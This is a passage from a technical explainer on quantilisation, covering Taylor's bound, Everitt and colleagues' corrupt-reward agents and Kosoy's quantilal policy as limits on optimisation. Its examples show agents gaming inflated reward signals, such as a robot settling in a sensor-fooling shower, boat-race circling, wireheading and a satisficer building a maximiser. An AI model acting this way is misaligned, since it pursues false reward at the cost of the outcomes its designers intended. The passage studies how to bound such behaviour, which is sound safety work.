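An option entirely inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/p, because the quantiliser divides the base probabilities by p to make them add up to 1. The option at the cut-off counts only in part, so its probability is at most D(a)/p, and every option below it has probability zero.

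Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/p) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution. A quantiliser that uses the top 10% therefore has an expected hidden cost at most 10 times that, and one that uses the top 1% at most 100 times. If one in 10,000 trading plans drawn from the base distribution would crash the market, a 10% quantiliser picks such a plan at most one time in 1,000.

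This bound holds for any hidden costs that are never negative, however they relate to the score. The designers don't need to know which options are harmful, only that harmful options are rare or mild under the base distribution. The bound is useless if they are common. It fails if hidden costs can be negative. Suppose half the options have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden cost of 1. The average cost under the base distribution is zero, so the bound is zero too. But if the harmful half scores higher, a 50% quantiliser chooses only from that half and has an expected cost of 1.

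Best-of-n sampling, a common way of using language models, has much the same property. A program draws n answers from the model and returns the one with the highest score. It can't return an answer it hasn't drawn, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely. In the example above, best-of-10 returns answer C about 18% of the time, compared with 20% for a 10% quantiliser. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the method's ability to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

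### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that quantilisation is the best rule of its kind. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates her theorem with a proof. Suppose true performance is the score minus the hidden cost, and the designers know only that the hidden cost averages at most k under the base distribution. By the bound above, the quantiliser's true performance is on average at least

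(its average score) − k/p

For any other rule for choosing, let F be the largest factor by which it multiplies an option's base probability. An adversary can put all the hidden cost on the option with that factor. If the option's base probability is D, its cost can be k/D, since the average cost under the base distribution is then exactly k. The rule picks this option with probability F × D, so the rule's expected hidden cost is F × k.

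A quantiliser with p = 1/F has the same worst-case damage as a rule with limit F. Its average score is at least as high, because it already gives every option at the top of the list as much probability as the limit allows. So for every rule, some quantiliser guarantees at least as much true performance.

A rule that sometimes picks an option with zero probability under the base distribution has no guarantee, because the adversary can make that option's hidden damage arbitrarily large without changing the average k. Carey points out that many methods that combine imitation with optimisation therefore lack the guarantee. They score each option by a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to what people do, then choose the best one. If the options form a continuum, such as all possible steering angles, any single option has a base probability of zero.

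The theorem does not tell the designers which p to use. Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution, and k is 0.005. The top fraction p has an average score of 1 − p/2, so the guaranteed performance is

1 − p/2 − 0.005/p

The guarantee is 0.495 for p = 100%, because sampling from the whole list doesn't use the score. It is also 0.495 for p = 1%, where the average score is almost 1 but the hidden cost may be as high as 0.5. The guarantee is highest at p = 10%, where it is 0.90.

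### A quantilising agent for corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to an agent that lives in a CRMDP and has to discover the rewards for itself. Their δ-quantilising agent has a threshold δ below 1 and behaves as follows:

1. Walk at random until it has visited every state at least once.
2. List all the states with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. Pick one of them at random, each with the same probability.
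4. Go there and stay.

A house-cleaning robot of this kind would look for many ways to get a high reward reading and pick one at random. If only the shower gives an inflated reading, and thirty other rooms give readings almost as high, the robot ends up in the shower one time in 31 on average.

Taylor's quantiliser fixes the share of options to keep, which determines the lowest acceptable score. Here the designers instead fix the lowest acceptable reward, and the number of states that reach it depends on the environment. The agent needs to visit each state only once because a state always gives the same reading. If readings were noisy, the agent could return to every state until it had a narrow enough confidence interval for that state's average reading. Everitt and colleagues state that the same long-run guarantee would then hold.

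The guarantee covers easy environments with at most q corrupt states. Let |S| be the number of states, and assume for now that none of them is known to be safe. With the threshold

δ = 1 − √(q/|S|)

the agent's time-averaged regret is in the long run at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

The proof begins with the list of states that reach the threshold. Call the number of states on it L. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case their true reward is 0. All the others have a correct reading, so their true reward is at least δ. The agent therefore earns, on average over its random choice, at least

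δ × (1 − q/L)

per step. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret is at most 1 − δ × (1 − q/L).

How long is the list? In an easy environment, at most a share δ of the states have a reward below δ, so at least (1 − δ) × |S| states reach the threshold. Putting this number in place of L gives a regret of at most

1 − δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ) × |S|))

It remains to choose δ. Write x for the share of corrupt states, q/|S|, and y for 1 − δ, the distance from the threshold to the maximum reward. The guaranteed reward is then

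(1 − y) × (1 − x/y) = 1 + x − (y + x/y)

A low threshold makes y large, so the agent may settle for a mediocre state, while a high threshold makes x/y large, because corrupt states may then make up much of the short list that remains. The sum y + x/y is smallest when the two terms are equal, at y = √x, which gives the threshold and the bound in the theorem.

| Share of corrupt states | Threshold δ | Largest share of the list that may be corrupt | Bound on regret per step |
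|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

If corruption is rare, the quantilising agent does much better in the worst case than the Bayesian agents. With a thousand risky states and two corrupt ones, both Bayesian agents can lose 0.999 per step, whereas the quantilising agent loses at most 0.09. The two results use the same assumptions, and the quantilising agent doesn't need a prior or any theory of how sensors fail.

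Quantilisation does badly in the five-room house, where two of the five rooms may be corrupt. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.37, so the robot chooses at random among the four rooms that read 0.4 or more. If rooms 1 and 5 are corrupt, the true rewards of those four rooms are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5, so the robot loses 0.5 per step. A robot that ignored its sensor and picked at random from all five rooms would lose 0.4, because it might pick room 1, which has a true reward of 1 but a reading of 0.2.

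In a large house, a blind choice loses at most about 0.5 per step, and the theorem guarantees a smaller loss only if fewer than about 8.6% of the states are corrupt. That limit is low partly because the bound is loose. The proof counts every sound state on the list as worth exactly δ, although many are worth more. With a threshold of 0, for instance, the agent chooses blindly among all the states, and the proof's formula gives a regret bound of 1, twice the true worst case.

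The guarantee is also an average over the agent's random choice. The agent chooses a state once and then stays there. If 1% of states are corrupt, up to one agent in ten could end up in a corrupt state and earn nothing from then on, while the other nine do well.

### Two gaps in the proof

The argument about the length of the list has a small mistake. The assumption about easy environments concerns true rewards, but the agent's list contains the states whose observed reward is at least δ. Corruption can make a good state look bad, so the list may be shorter than the length given in the proof.

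Suppose a house has 1,000 rooms with true rewards of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and that ten may be corrupt. 101 of the rooms have true rewards at or above the threshold of 0.9. If the ten faults hide ten of these good rooms, only 91 remain on the list, and the proof needs at least 100. This does not harm the agent, because a fault that hides a good room cannot also make a bad one look good.

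| What the ten faults do | Rooms on the list | Bad rooms on the list | Share of bad rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide ten good rooms | 91 | 0 | 0% |
| Hide five good rooms and inflate five bad ones | 101 | 5 | 5% |
| Inflate ten bad rooms | 111 | 10 | 9% |

The proof allows for bad rooms to make up 10% of the list, and none of these cases reaches that.

The same holds in general. Let g be the number of states that truly reach the threshold. If corruption hides h of them and inflates b bad states, the share of bad states on the list is

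b/(g − h + b)

Since h + b is at most q, and g is greater than q at the theorem's threshold, this share is largest when every fault inflates a bad state. It is then q/(g + q), which is less than the q/g used in the proof. The list also can't be empty, because there are too few faults to hide all the good states. The theorem's bound therefore still holds.

The other gap matters more to anyone using the formula. Everitt and colleagues divide q by the total number of states, but their assumption about high rewards covers only the risky ones. The formula is correct if no state is safe. If there are safe states, they may all have low rewards, and counting them makes corruption look rarer than it is among the risky states.

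Suppose 900 of the 1,000 rooms are safe and worth 0, and the other 100 have true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Ten faults out of 1,000 rooms would give a threshold of 0.9 and a bound of 0.19. However, only 11 rooms truly reach 0.9, and the faults can add the ten worst risky rooms to the list. The average true reward on the list is then about 0.52, so the agent loses 0.48 per step, far more than the bound permits. Dividing by the number of risky rooms instead corrects the bound, but makes it much weaker: the threshold falls to 0.68 and the bound rises to 0.53. Safe rooms that reach the threshold can only help, since they add sound rooms to the list.

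### The same bound in Taylor's terms

The central step of the proof is Taylor's bound applied to states. Let the base distribution give every state the same probability, 1/|S|, and let the hidden cost be 1 in a corrupt state and 0 elsewhere. A choice from the base distribution lands in a corrupt state with a probability of at most q/|S|. The agent keeps L states out of |S|, so its top fraction p is L/|S|. By Taylor's bound, its chance of landing in a corrupt state is at most

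(q/|S|) × (|S|/L) = q/L

which is the term in the proof. The threshold δ is needed only for the other half of the argument, to ensure that the sound states on the list are worth having.

This also explains the square root. With 1% of states corrupt, the agent keeps about the top 10%, and its chance of landing in a corrupt state rises from 1% to at most 10%. If only 0.01% of states were corrupt, the agent could keep only the top 1%, and its chance of landing in a corrupt state would be at most 1%. Making corruption 100 times rarer therefore lets the agent be ten times as selective while also lowering the limit on its risk by a factor of ten, the square root of 100.

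Taylor had in mind an informative base distribution, such as a record of what people do, in which disastrous actions are rare because people avoid them. A uniform distribution over states lacks this information, so it makes corruption rare only if few of the states are corrupt, which depends on how the designers divide the world into states.

### Why randomness helps against badly placed faults

An agent can do better by deciding at random. Everitt and colleagues compare quantilisation with Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, moves the smaller items in front of it and the larger ones behind it, then repeats this on each part. For n items, this takes on the order of n log n steps on average but n² in the worst case. If the program always picks the first item, a list already in order is one of the worst cases, because each round splits off only one item.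 Sorting 1,000 items then takes about 500,000 comparisons, compared with an average of about 11,000 for a list in random order.

Lists that are already in order are common in practice, so programmers often shuffle the list first. No list is then reliably bad, because the number of comparisons depends on the shuffle rather than the original order. If the lists already arrived in random order, shuffling wouldn't help.

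Random choice protects an agent in the same way. If a rule always picks the same state for the same readings, there is an environment in which that state is corrupt. If the agent instead picks uniformly at random among 100 states, and ten are corrupt, it has a one in ten chance of picking a corrupt state, whichever ten they are. This holds even in the worst environment, because which states are corrupt can't depend on a draw the agent has not yet made.

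Suppose a house has 1,000 rooms with reward readings spaced evenly from 0.001 to 1. The true reward is 0 in ten of the rooms and equal to the reading in the rest. If those ten rooms are a random sample, an agent that goes to the room with the highest reading has a 1% chance of choosing a bad room and earns 0.99 per step on average. A quantilising agent that picks at random among rooms with readings of at least 0.9 has the same 1% chance, but it earns 0.94 on average because it often picks a room with a lower reading. If the ten bad rooms have the highest readings, the first agent earns nothing, while the quantilising agent still earns about 0.85 on average.

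Corruption counts as random here only if it is unrelated to the readings. Ten leaky showers in ten randomly chosen rooms would not meet this condition if each made the sensor read 1, because they would be at the top of the ranking wherever they were in the house. In the shower and boat race examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which Everitt and colleagues remark would be very unlikely if corruption fell on states at random. An agent that seeks high readings will tend to find whatever inflates them, so it can end up preferring corrupt states without any ill-intentioned adversary.

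They also connect the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that most measures of success stop being good measures once people use them as targets. Taken literally, the law would make reinforcement learning pointless, since the agent's reward is always its target. On a softer reading, reward remains a useful measure as long as the agent does not pursue it too hard. The top fraction p, or the threshold δ, limits how hard the agent pursues it.

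### Why a threshold or a little randomness is not enough

Satisficing, an older proposal for restraining optimisation, means accepting any option that is good enough. The δ-quantilising agent accepts states in this way, but the threshold alone offers no protection. The shower has an observed reward of 1, so it passes any threshold, and an agent that may take any acceptable state can take the shower every time. MIRI mentions a more elaborate version of this objection, in which a satisficing agent builds a second agent that maximises the score, because this is a very effective way to reach the required level. A quantiliser is unlikely to do so if building a maximiser is rare under the base distribution, since the 1/p bound applies to that action too.

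Many ordinary learning algorithms already choose some of their actions at random, but Everitt and colleagues show that two of the most common ones still lack this protection. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it chooses at random from all the actions. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, which rises exponentially with the action's estimated value.

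In their example, many actions lead to a corrupt state and only one leads to a sound state. The robot with 100 buttons illustrates this if only one button now leads to the kitchen, where the true and observed rewards are both 0.99. The other 99 lead to the shower, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0.

- With ε at 10%, the ε-greedy robot presses a shower button on purpose 90% of the time. When it presses a button at random, it still goes to the shower 99 times out of 100. In all, it spends 99.9% of its time there.
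- The softmax robot values each shower button slightly more than the kitchen button, so the kitchen button is never the more probable one. With 100 buttons, it presses the kitchen button at most 1% of the time.

More randomness hardly helps, because even a robot that presses every button at random spends 99% of its time in the shower. Both robots therefore lose at least 0.98 per step, out of a possible 0.99.

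The δ-quantilising robot picks one of the two rooms at random and presses a button that leads there. Both rooms qualify at any threshold up to 0.99, so it settles in the kitchen half the time and loses 0.495 per step on average. That loss is still heavy, as expected when half of all states are corrupt, but it does not grow with the number of buttons.

The robots differ in what they randomise over. A quantiliser that ranked the 100 buttons instead of the two rooms, with a uniform base distribution, would fail as badly as the softmax robot. The 99 shower buttons would rank highest, so it would never press the kitchen button unless p was above 99%. Taylor's bound would still hold but be useless, because a button chosen from the base distribution already leads to the shower 99% of the time.

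## Does the guarantee survive in tasks with many steps?

The guarantee holds in a weaker form if the agent makes one random choice at the start and sticks to it. If the agent instead quantilises separately at every step, the protection can disappear within a few steps.

The δ-quantilising agent picks one state and stays there, but in most tasks standing still would earn no reward. A cleaning robot has to move from room to room, and a delivery robot spends most of its time travelling between deliveries. Such an agent has to choose among policies instead of states, and the result depends on which policies it samples from.

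### Many policies, one corrupt state

Everitt and colleagues explain why the obvious approach, picking at random from all policies with a high observed reward, typically gives no good guarantee. If there are many ways to enter and leave a corrupt state with a high observed reward, many of these policies get their reward there, and the random choice only determines which route the agent takes to the same false reward.

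Suppose a robot can stay in the shower or the kitchen for only one step, and must then walk through a passage, where the reward is 0, before it can return. Ten passages lead from the shower back to the shower, and one leads from the kitchen back to the kitchen, so the robot has eleven policies to choose from. The shower has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, while the kitchen's observed and true rewards are both 0.9. The average observed reward per step is therefore 0.5 for each shower policy and 0.45 for the kitchen policy. If the robot picks a policy at random, it ends up with the shower ten times out of eleven, and its true reward averages about 0.04 per step. The robot with 100 buttons had the same problem, because 99 of its options were duplicates of one bad option.

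### Which states supply a policy's reward

The agent therefore has to ensure that the policies in the draw get their rewards from different states. Everitt and colleagues consider stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. They assume that under any such policy the share of time spent in each state settles down in the long run, at values that don't depend on where the agent started. A state's contribution to a policy is then

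(long-run share of time in the state) × (observed reward of the state)

and the contributions of all states add up to the policy's average observed reward.

A set of n states supports a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/n to the observed reward per step, so that together they contribute at least δ. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that goes round a loop of four states, s₁ to s₄, and spends a quarter of its time in each. The observed reward is 1 in s₂ and s₄ and 0 in the other two.

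| State | Share of time | Observed reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ | ¼ | 1 | ¼ |
| s₃ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| s₄ | ¼ | 1 | ¼ |

The set {s₂, s₄} supports the policy at δ = ½ because each of its two states contributes the required ½ ÷ 2 = ¼. If s₂ is corrupt and worthless, the policy still earns ¼ from s₄. The set {s₂} alone would support the policy only at δ = ¼.

A set's level is its size times its smallest contribution, so uneven contributions reduce it. If the observed reward in s₄ were 0.6, the two contributions would be 0.25 and 0.15. The policy would then average 0.4, but the pair would support the policy only at δ = 0.3.

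### The general quantilising agent

Everitt and colleagues' general agent uses these sets as follows:

1. Estimate the average observed reward of every stationary policy, and each state's contribution to it.
2. Choose a collection of sets of states that don't overlap, each supporting some policy at level δ. If several collections are possible, take one that covers as many states as possible. If there is none, stop, because δ is too high.
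3. Pick one of the covered states at random, each with the same probability.
4. Follow the policy whose set contains that state.

A policy's chance of selection is therefore proportional to the size of its set. This favours policies that collect reward in many places, and it is very unlikely that all of those places are corrupt.

Suppose three loops are available, and every second room in each loop reads 1, so each loop has an average reading of 0.5. The loops have one, three and six rewarded rooms. At most one of these ten rooms is corrupt, and a corrupt room is worth 0.

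| Loop that contains the corrupt room | Average true reward if larger loops are more likely | Average true reward if all loops are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| One rewarded room | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Three rewarded rooms | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Six rewarded rooms | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The location of the fault makes no difference under the agent's rule. If the robot instead chose each loop with equal probability, the worst case would be a fault in the smallest loop, because the robot would then lose everything one time in three.

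Everitt and colleagues speculate that in the boat race, a quantilising agent could choose from a wide range of winning policies by giving up only about 20% of its observed reward. It would also help if racing took the boat past more targets than circling did. If the agent chose at random among three targets on the circular route and thirty others along the course, it would circle only one time in eleven.

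### Proof of the general bound

Write |Sδ| for the number of states in all the supporting sets together, and suppose that at most q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's time-averaged regret is in the long run at most

1 − δ × (1 − q/|Sδ|)

provided that at least one supporting set exists. Let nᵢ be the number of states in set i, and qᵢ the number of corrupt states among them.

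1. Each state in set i contributes at least δ/nᵢ in observed reward to policy i.
2. In the worst case, the qᵢ corrupt states have a true reward of 0. The readings in the other states are correct, so policy i earns a true reward of at least (nᵢ − qᵢ) × δ/nᵢ per step. States outside the set can only add to this, since no reward is negative.
3. The agent follows policy i with probability nᵢ/|Sδ|. Multiplying by this probability cancels nᵢ, so policy i adds at least (nᵢ − qᵢ) × δ/|Sδ| to the agent's expected true reward.
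4. The sets don't overlap, so the numbers nᵢ add up to |Sδ| and the numbers qᵢ add up to at most q. The total is at least δ × (1 − q/|Sδ|).

No policy can earn more than 1 per step, and subtracting the agent's reward from 1 gives the bound.

The fourth step fails if sets can overlap. In the house with eleven loops, all ten policies that use the shower could have the set {shower}, so one fault would count ten times in the proof. Without overlap, the shower belongs to at most one set. At δ = 0.45, the agent covers the shower and the kitchen, so |Sδ| is 2 and the agent earns at least 0.45 × (1 − ½) = 0.225 on average, over five times as much as the robot that picked a loop at random.

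In an easy environment, where the agent can stay in any state, each well-rewarded state can form its own set, paired with the policy of going to that state and staying there. The general agent then behaves like the simple one and has the same bound.

Taken literally, however, the assumption about long-run shares rules this case out. Under the policy "stay where you are", a robot spends all its time in whichever room it started in, so the shares depend on the start. The slip is harmless because the proof only needs the shares to be independent of the start for the policies the agent might draw. "Go to the kitchen and stay there" and "go to the kitchen and circle there" both meet this requirement.

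### How travelling weakens the bound

The general bound can be much worse than the simple one when rewarded states are far apart. Suppose the agent can spend at most a tenth of its time in states with any reward, true or observed. No reading exceeds 1, so the contributions to a policy add up to at most 0.1, and no set can support the policy at a level δ above 0.1. The bound is therefore at least 0.9, even if nothing is corrupt.

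Keeping regret below 1 is no achievement in this example, because no policy can earn more than 0.1 per step, so an agent that earned nothing would have a regret of at most 0.1. Everitt and colleagues accept that the bound is weak in such cases, but they still consider a regret below 1 a significant improvement, given how badly the Bayesian agents can do.

Much of the looseness comes from the last line of the proof, which compares the agent with an imaginary policy that earns 1 at every step. Regret actually compares it with the best policy for the environment. Let ρ be the highest average true reward that any policy can earn there in the long run. The first four steps of the proof don't change, and subtracting from ρ instead of 1 gives a regret of at most

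ρ − δ × (1 − q/|Sδ|)

Suppose a delivery robot's round takes 1,000 steps and passes through 100 rewarded rooms, each with an observed reward of 1. Suppose also that no route has more than a tenth of its steps in rewarded rooms. Then ρ is at most 0.1, and the 100 rooms support the round at δ = 0.1. If at most four rooms are corrupt, the robot earns at least 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.096 per step. The original bound on its regret is 0.904, and the sharper bound is 0.004, or 4% of what it could have earned.

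The designers can't read ρ off the reward signal, since the true rewards are hidden. They may be able to bound it from travel times alone, as in this example. If they know that faults only raise readings, they can also use the highest average observed reward of any policy as an upper bound, because no policy's true reward can then exceed its observed reward. The agent estimates this average anyway. This second method fails if faults can lower the readings in good rooms, since the best policy might then appear to earn little.

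The sharper bound doesn't help when reward comes from only a few places. If the robot's round passed through five rewarded rooms instead of 100, and it still spent a tenth of its time in them, with up to four of them corrupt, the guarantee would fall to 0.1 × (1 − ⅘) = 0.02, and the robot could lose 80% of the available reward.

### An agent for theory only

Everitt and colleagues describe their general agent as suitable "for theoretical purposes only". Its first step is to follow every policy long enough to estimate how often it visits each state, which is impractical. If a policy assigns one fixed action to every state, there are |A|^|S| policies. A house with ten rooms and two actions has 1,024, and a grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves has about 3 × 10¹⁷. Policies that randomise form a continuum, so the agent couldn't try them all even in principle. The second step, finding sets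 that don't overlap and cover as many states as possible, is also a hard computational problem. Everitt and colleagues leave a practical approximation to future research, along with the question of how an agent might adjust δ as it learns.

### Quantilising at every step

An agent could apply Taylor's quantiliser afresh at every step, using a base distribution over single actions. This seems to take less computation, but the guarantee weakens with each step because the factors by which quantilising can increase expected harm multiply.

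With a top fraction p, quantilisation makes any single action at most 1/p times as likely as under the base distribution. A sequence of k actions has a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its limit is

(1/p)^k

The environment's transition probabilities are the same whether the robot quantilises or follows the base distribution, so they cancel out of the ratio between the two. With p = 10%, quantilising at every step can make a sequence of three actions up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely. Suppose one run in 10,000 under the base distribution contains a disastrous sequence of three actions. A robot that quantilises at each of the three steps may carry out that sequence in up to one run in ten.

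Selecting less strictly at each step reduces the problem, but it also makes the agent less useful. To keep the total factor at 10 over three steps, the robot would have to keep the top 46% of actions at each step. Over 100 steps, it would have to keep the top 97.7%, which is almost the same as imitating the base distribution.

Carey avoids this multiplication by choosing once among complete policies and scoring each by its total reward over an episode. If the choice is made from the top 10%, the factor is 10, however long the episode lasts. But the designers then need a base distribution over complete policies, and ten times as many samples for each policy they accept.

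As with the 100 buttons, the factor is useless if the base distribution is bad. In the house with eleven loops, a policy drawn uniformly already leads to the shower ten times out of eleven. Everitt and colleagues' supporting sets solve this problem without a base distribution, by counting the shower only once however many routes lead to it.

### Repeated games

The simplest tasks with many steps are repeated games, in which the agent faces the same kind of decision each round and its choices don't affect later rounds. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly even in these games.

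Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds, and its score is the sum of the two numbers. The base distribution is uniform, and the agent keeps the top 2%. It can apply this cutoff to each number separately or to the pair.

| | Each round separately | Both rounds together |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may choose | Any two numbers of at least 0.98 | Any two numbers that add up to at least 1.8 |
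| Average total score | 1.98 | 1.87 |
| Largest possible increase in hidden cost | 2,500 times | 50 times |

An adversary can put all the hidden cost on pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.98. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 2,500 games. The agent that quantilises each round separately produces one in every game, and the other agent produces one once in 50 games. The first agent therefore scores slightly higher but is fifty times as likely as the other to incur the hidden cost.

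In Taylor's treatment, the guarantee survives when an agent quantilises each round separately, under an extra assumption. The hidden cost of the whole game must be the sum of a separate cost for each round, which depends only on the action in that round. Each round's expected cost is then at most 1/p times its value under the base distribution, so the same bound holds for the total, however many rounds there are.

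Taylor also showed why it may be dangerous to assume that costs are additive across steps. In one example, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros and then runs the record as a program. No single trade does any harm, and whatever the system does, each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution. But a system that always produced one particular sequence of 100 trades would make that sequence about 10³⁰ times as likely. If the sequence encoded a harmful program, all of the damage would come from the pattern of trades. A system that quantilised each trade separately would have no tendency to produce such a pattern, but a limit that assumes additive costs would not rule out a system that did.

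In most tasks with many steps, each action affects which state comes next, which further complicates the guarantee. Suppose a robot can reach a damaged room only by making three unusual choices in a row, each of which has a 10% chance under the base distribution. All the harm happens in that room, so it is additive over time, but a robot that quantilised at every step could still make the visit 1,000 times as likely. The agent therefore needs a limit on how often it visits states as well as on how often it chooses actions.

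### Kosoy's quantilal policy

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works with such a limit. The setting is a finite decision process whose transition function is known, together with a reference policy σ that serves as the base distribution. Later steps count for less than earlier ones, by a constant factor λ per step. For any policy π, let Zπ(s) be the share of this weighted time that it spends in state s. A policy is "quantilal" if it maximises

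Σ Zπ(s) × R(s) − η × (largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s) over all states s)

The sum is the average reward of π. The ratio compares how often π and σ visit a state, and η sets the penalty on the largest ratio. If π enters a state that σ never visits, the ratio is infinite, which rules π out.

The penalty is Taylor's worst-case limit on hidden costs, applied to the time a policy spends in each state. If hidden costs average at most η under the reference policy, then under π they average at most η times the largest ratio, over all states, of the time π spends in a state to the time the reference policy spends there. A quantilal policy therefore has the highest guaranteed reward after hidden costs are subtracted.

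This result carries over directly to a corrupt reward MDP. Let R be the observed reward, and let the hidden cost of a state be the amount by which its observed reward exceeds its true reward. If the observed reward overstates the reference policy's true reward by at most η per step on average, the expression above is a lower bound on the true reward of π. The guarantee doesn't require a limit q on the number of corrupt states, and readings that are too low can't break it. Instead, the designers have to know how much the sensor might overstate reward in the states the reference policy usually visits.

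Suppose a robot can move freely among three rooms, and λ is so close to 1 that its starting room hardly matters. The reference policy spends 50% of its time in the cellar, where the observed reward is 0.2, 40% in the kitchen, where it is 0.6, and 10% in the shower, where it is 1. Let η be 0.05.

| Policy | Average reading | Largest ratio | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reference policy | 0.44 | 1 | 0.39 |
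| Always in the kitchen | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.475 |
| Always in the shower | 1.00 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Alternate between kitchen and shower | 0.80 | 5 | 0.55 |
| At random, 80% kitchen and 20% shower | 0.68 | 2 | 0.58 |

The random policy in the last row is the quantilal one. It visits both the kitchen and the shower twice as often as the reference policy does, so an adversary gains nothing by shifting hidden cost from one room to the other. It is an ordinary 50% quantiliser applied to time spent in rooms. If walls and corridors restricted the robot's movements, it might be unable to divide its time in exactly those proportions, and a quantilal policy would then be the best achievable compromise.

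### Why the policy is random but needs no memory

An agent that only maximises reward never needs to randomise. Its average reward is a weighted sum of the time it spends in each state, so mixing two policies gives no more reward than the better of the two. But a mixture can have a smaller largest ratio than either policy, and therefore a better guarantee. The largest ratio is 2.5 for "always in the kitchen" and 10 for "always in the shower". Mixing them in the proportions 80 to 20 lowers it to 2, because neither room now takes up all of the robot's time.

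A quantilal policy can still be stationary, meaning that it needs no memory of earlier steps, because its guarantee depends only on how much time it spends in each state. Any policy, however complicated its use of the past, chooses each action with some frequency when it is in the kitchen, in the shower and so on. A stationary policy that chooses actions with the same frequencies will, on average, move between the rooms in the same way. It therefore spends the same weighted time in every room and has the same guarantee.

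This also makes the policy practical to compute. Instead of searching through policies, Kosoy works with φ(s, a), the share of weighted time that the agent spends in state s and takes action a there. The shares have to meet four conditions:

- They are never negative, and they add up to 1.
- They balance. The time spent in each state matches the time that flows into it from other states and from the start of the run.
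- They are zero in every state that the reference policy never visits.
- For every other state s, the average reward minus η × Zπ(s)/Zσ(s) is at least V, a number that stands for the guarantee.

The goal is to maximise V. All the conditions are linear in φ and V, so this is a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time. The policy follows from the solution. For example, if the robot spends 10% of its total time in the hall, and 7% of its total time taking the kitchen door from the hall, it takes that door 70% of the time it is in the hall. Kosoy had earlier shown how to approximate a quantilal policy as closely as desired in polynomial time. Solving the linear programme gives an exact one if all the numbers in the problem are rational.

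For the grid with 25 tiles and five moves, Kosoy's programme has 126 unknowns, whereas Everitt and colleagues' general agent of 2017 would have to try about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies. But the two methods solve different problems. Kosoy's method needs the full transition function, the observed reward of every state, and a reference policy whose reward the sensor doesn't overstate by much. The 2017 agent needs no reference policy and starts out without knowing the transitions or the rewards.

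The method accounts for compounding. If the reference policy reaches the damaged room only once in 1,000 runs and another policy goes there every time, the ratio is 1,000. With η at 0.05, the penalty is 50, far more than any reward between 0 and 1 could offset.

The guarantee is harder to extend to harmful patterns, because the hidden cost has to belong to a state. To include the trading system's secret program, the designers would have to make the whole record of trades part of the state. After 100 trades there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states would be far too slow.

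## When does randomising stop protecting the agent?

Quantilisation protects an agent only while bad options are rare in the distribution it samples from. For the δ-quantilising agent, whether they are rare depends on how the designers count states.

### Counting states

Suppose a house has 1,000 rooms with true rewards of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The shower is the worst room but reads 1, and all the other readings are correct. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the theorem gives a threshold of about 0.968 and a regret bound of 0.06. Besides the shower, 32 rooms reach the threshold, so the robot ends up in the shower one time in 33.

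Now suppose the designers describe the shower as 250 states, one for each spot where the robot can stand under the water. The house hasn't changed, but 250 of its 1,249 states are now corrupt, and the formula gives a bound of 0.69. If the robot kept the old threshold, it would end up in the shower 89% of the time, because 250 of the 282 states on its list are there. With the threshold the formula now gives, 0.55, it would still end up there 36% of the time. Strictly speaking, the theorem no longer applies, because a fifth of the states have a true reward close to 0, so the environment no longer counts as easy.

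Dividing every room into 250 states would have made no difference. The harm comes from describing the corrupt part of the world in more detail than the rest, and some faults have the same effect on their own. If a soaking permanently ruins the sensor, at least half the states are corrupt, and the bound is 0.91 or worse.

Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful about wireheading. They suggest that policies that seize the reward channel may be rare, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. A quantilising agent might then be less likely to wirehead, though it might have to give up a lot of observed reward. This argument counts sequences of actions instead of states. A fault can be rare among one and common among the other, so designers have to decide which to count before they can say how well the agent is protected.

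### Where the base distribution comes from

A non-uniform base distribution can solve the counting problem. If people spend 0.1% of their time in the shower, that share stays the same when someone divides the shower into 250 states. By Taylor's bound, an agent that keeps the top 10% of such a distribution ends up in the shower at most 1% of the time, however many states the designers divide it into.

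The designers then need a distribution they can trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists where to find one among the open problems of quantilisation, along with how to estimate the expected error under it and how much risk to accept. The usual proposal is to take the distribution from human behaviour. Carey justifies this by comparing the designer to a teacher, who may leave something out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. For example, the owner can leave the shower out of her instructions if she also never sends the robot there.

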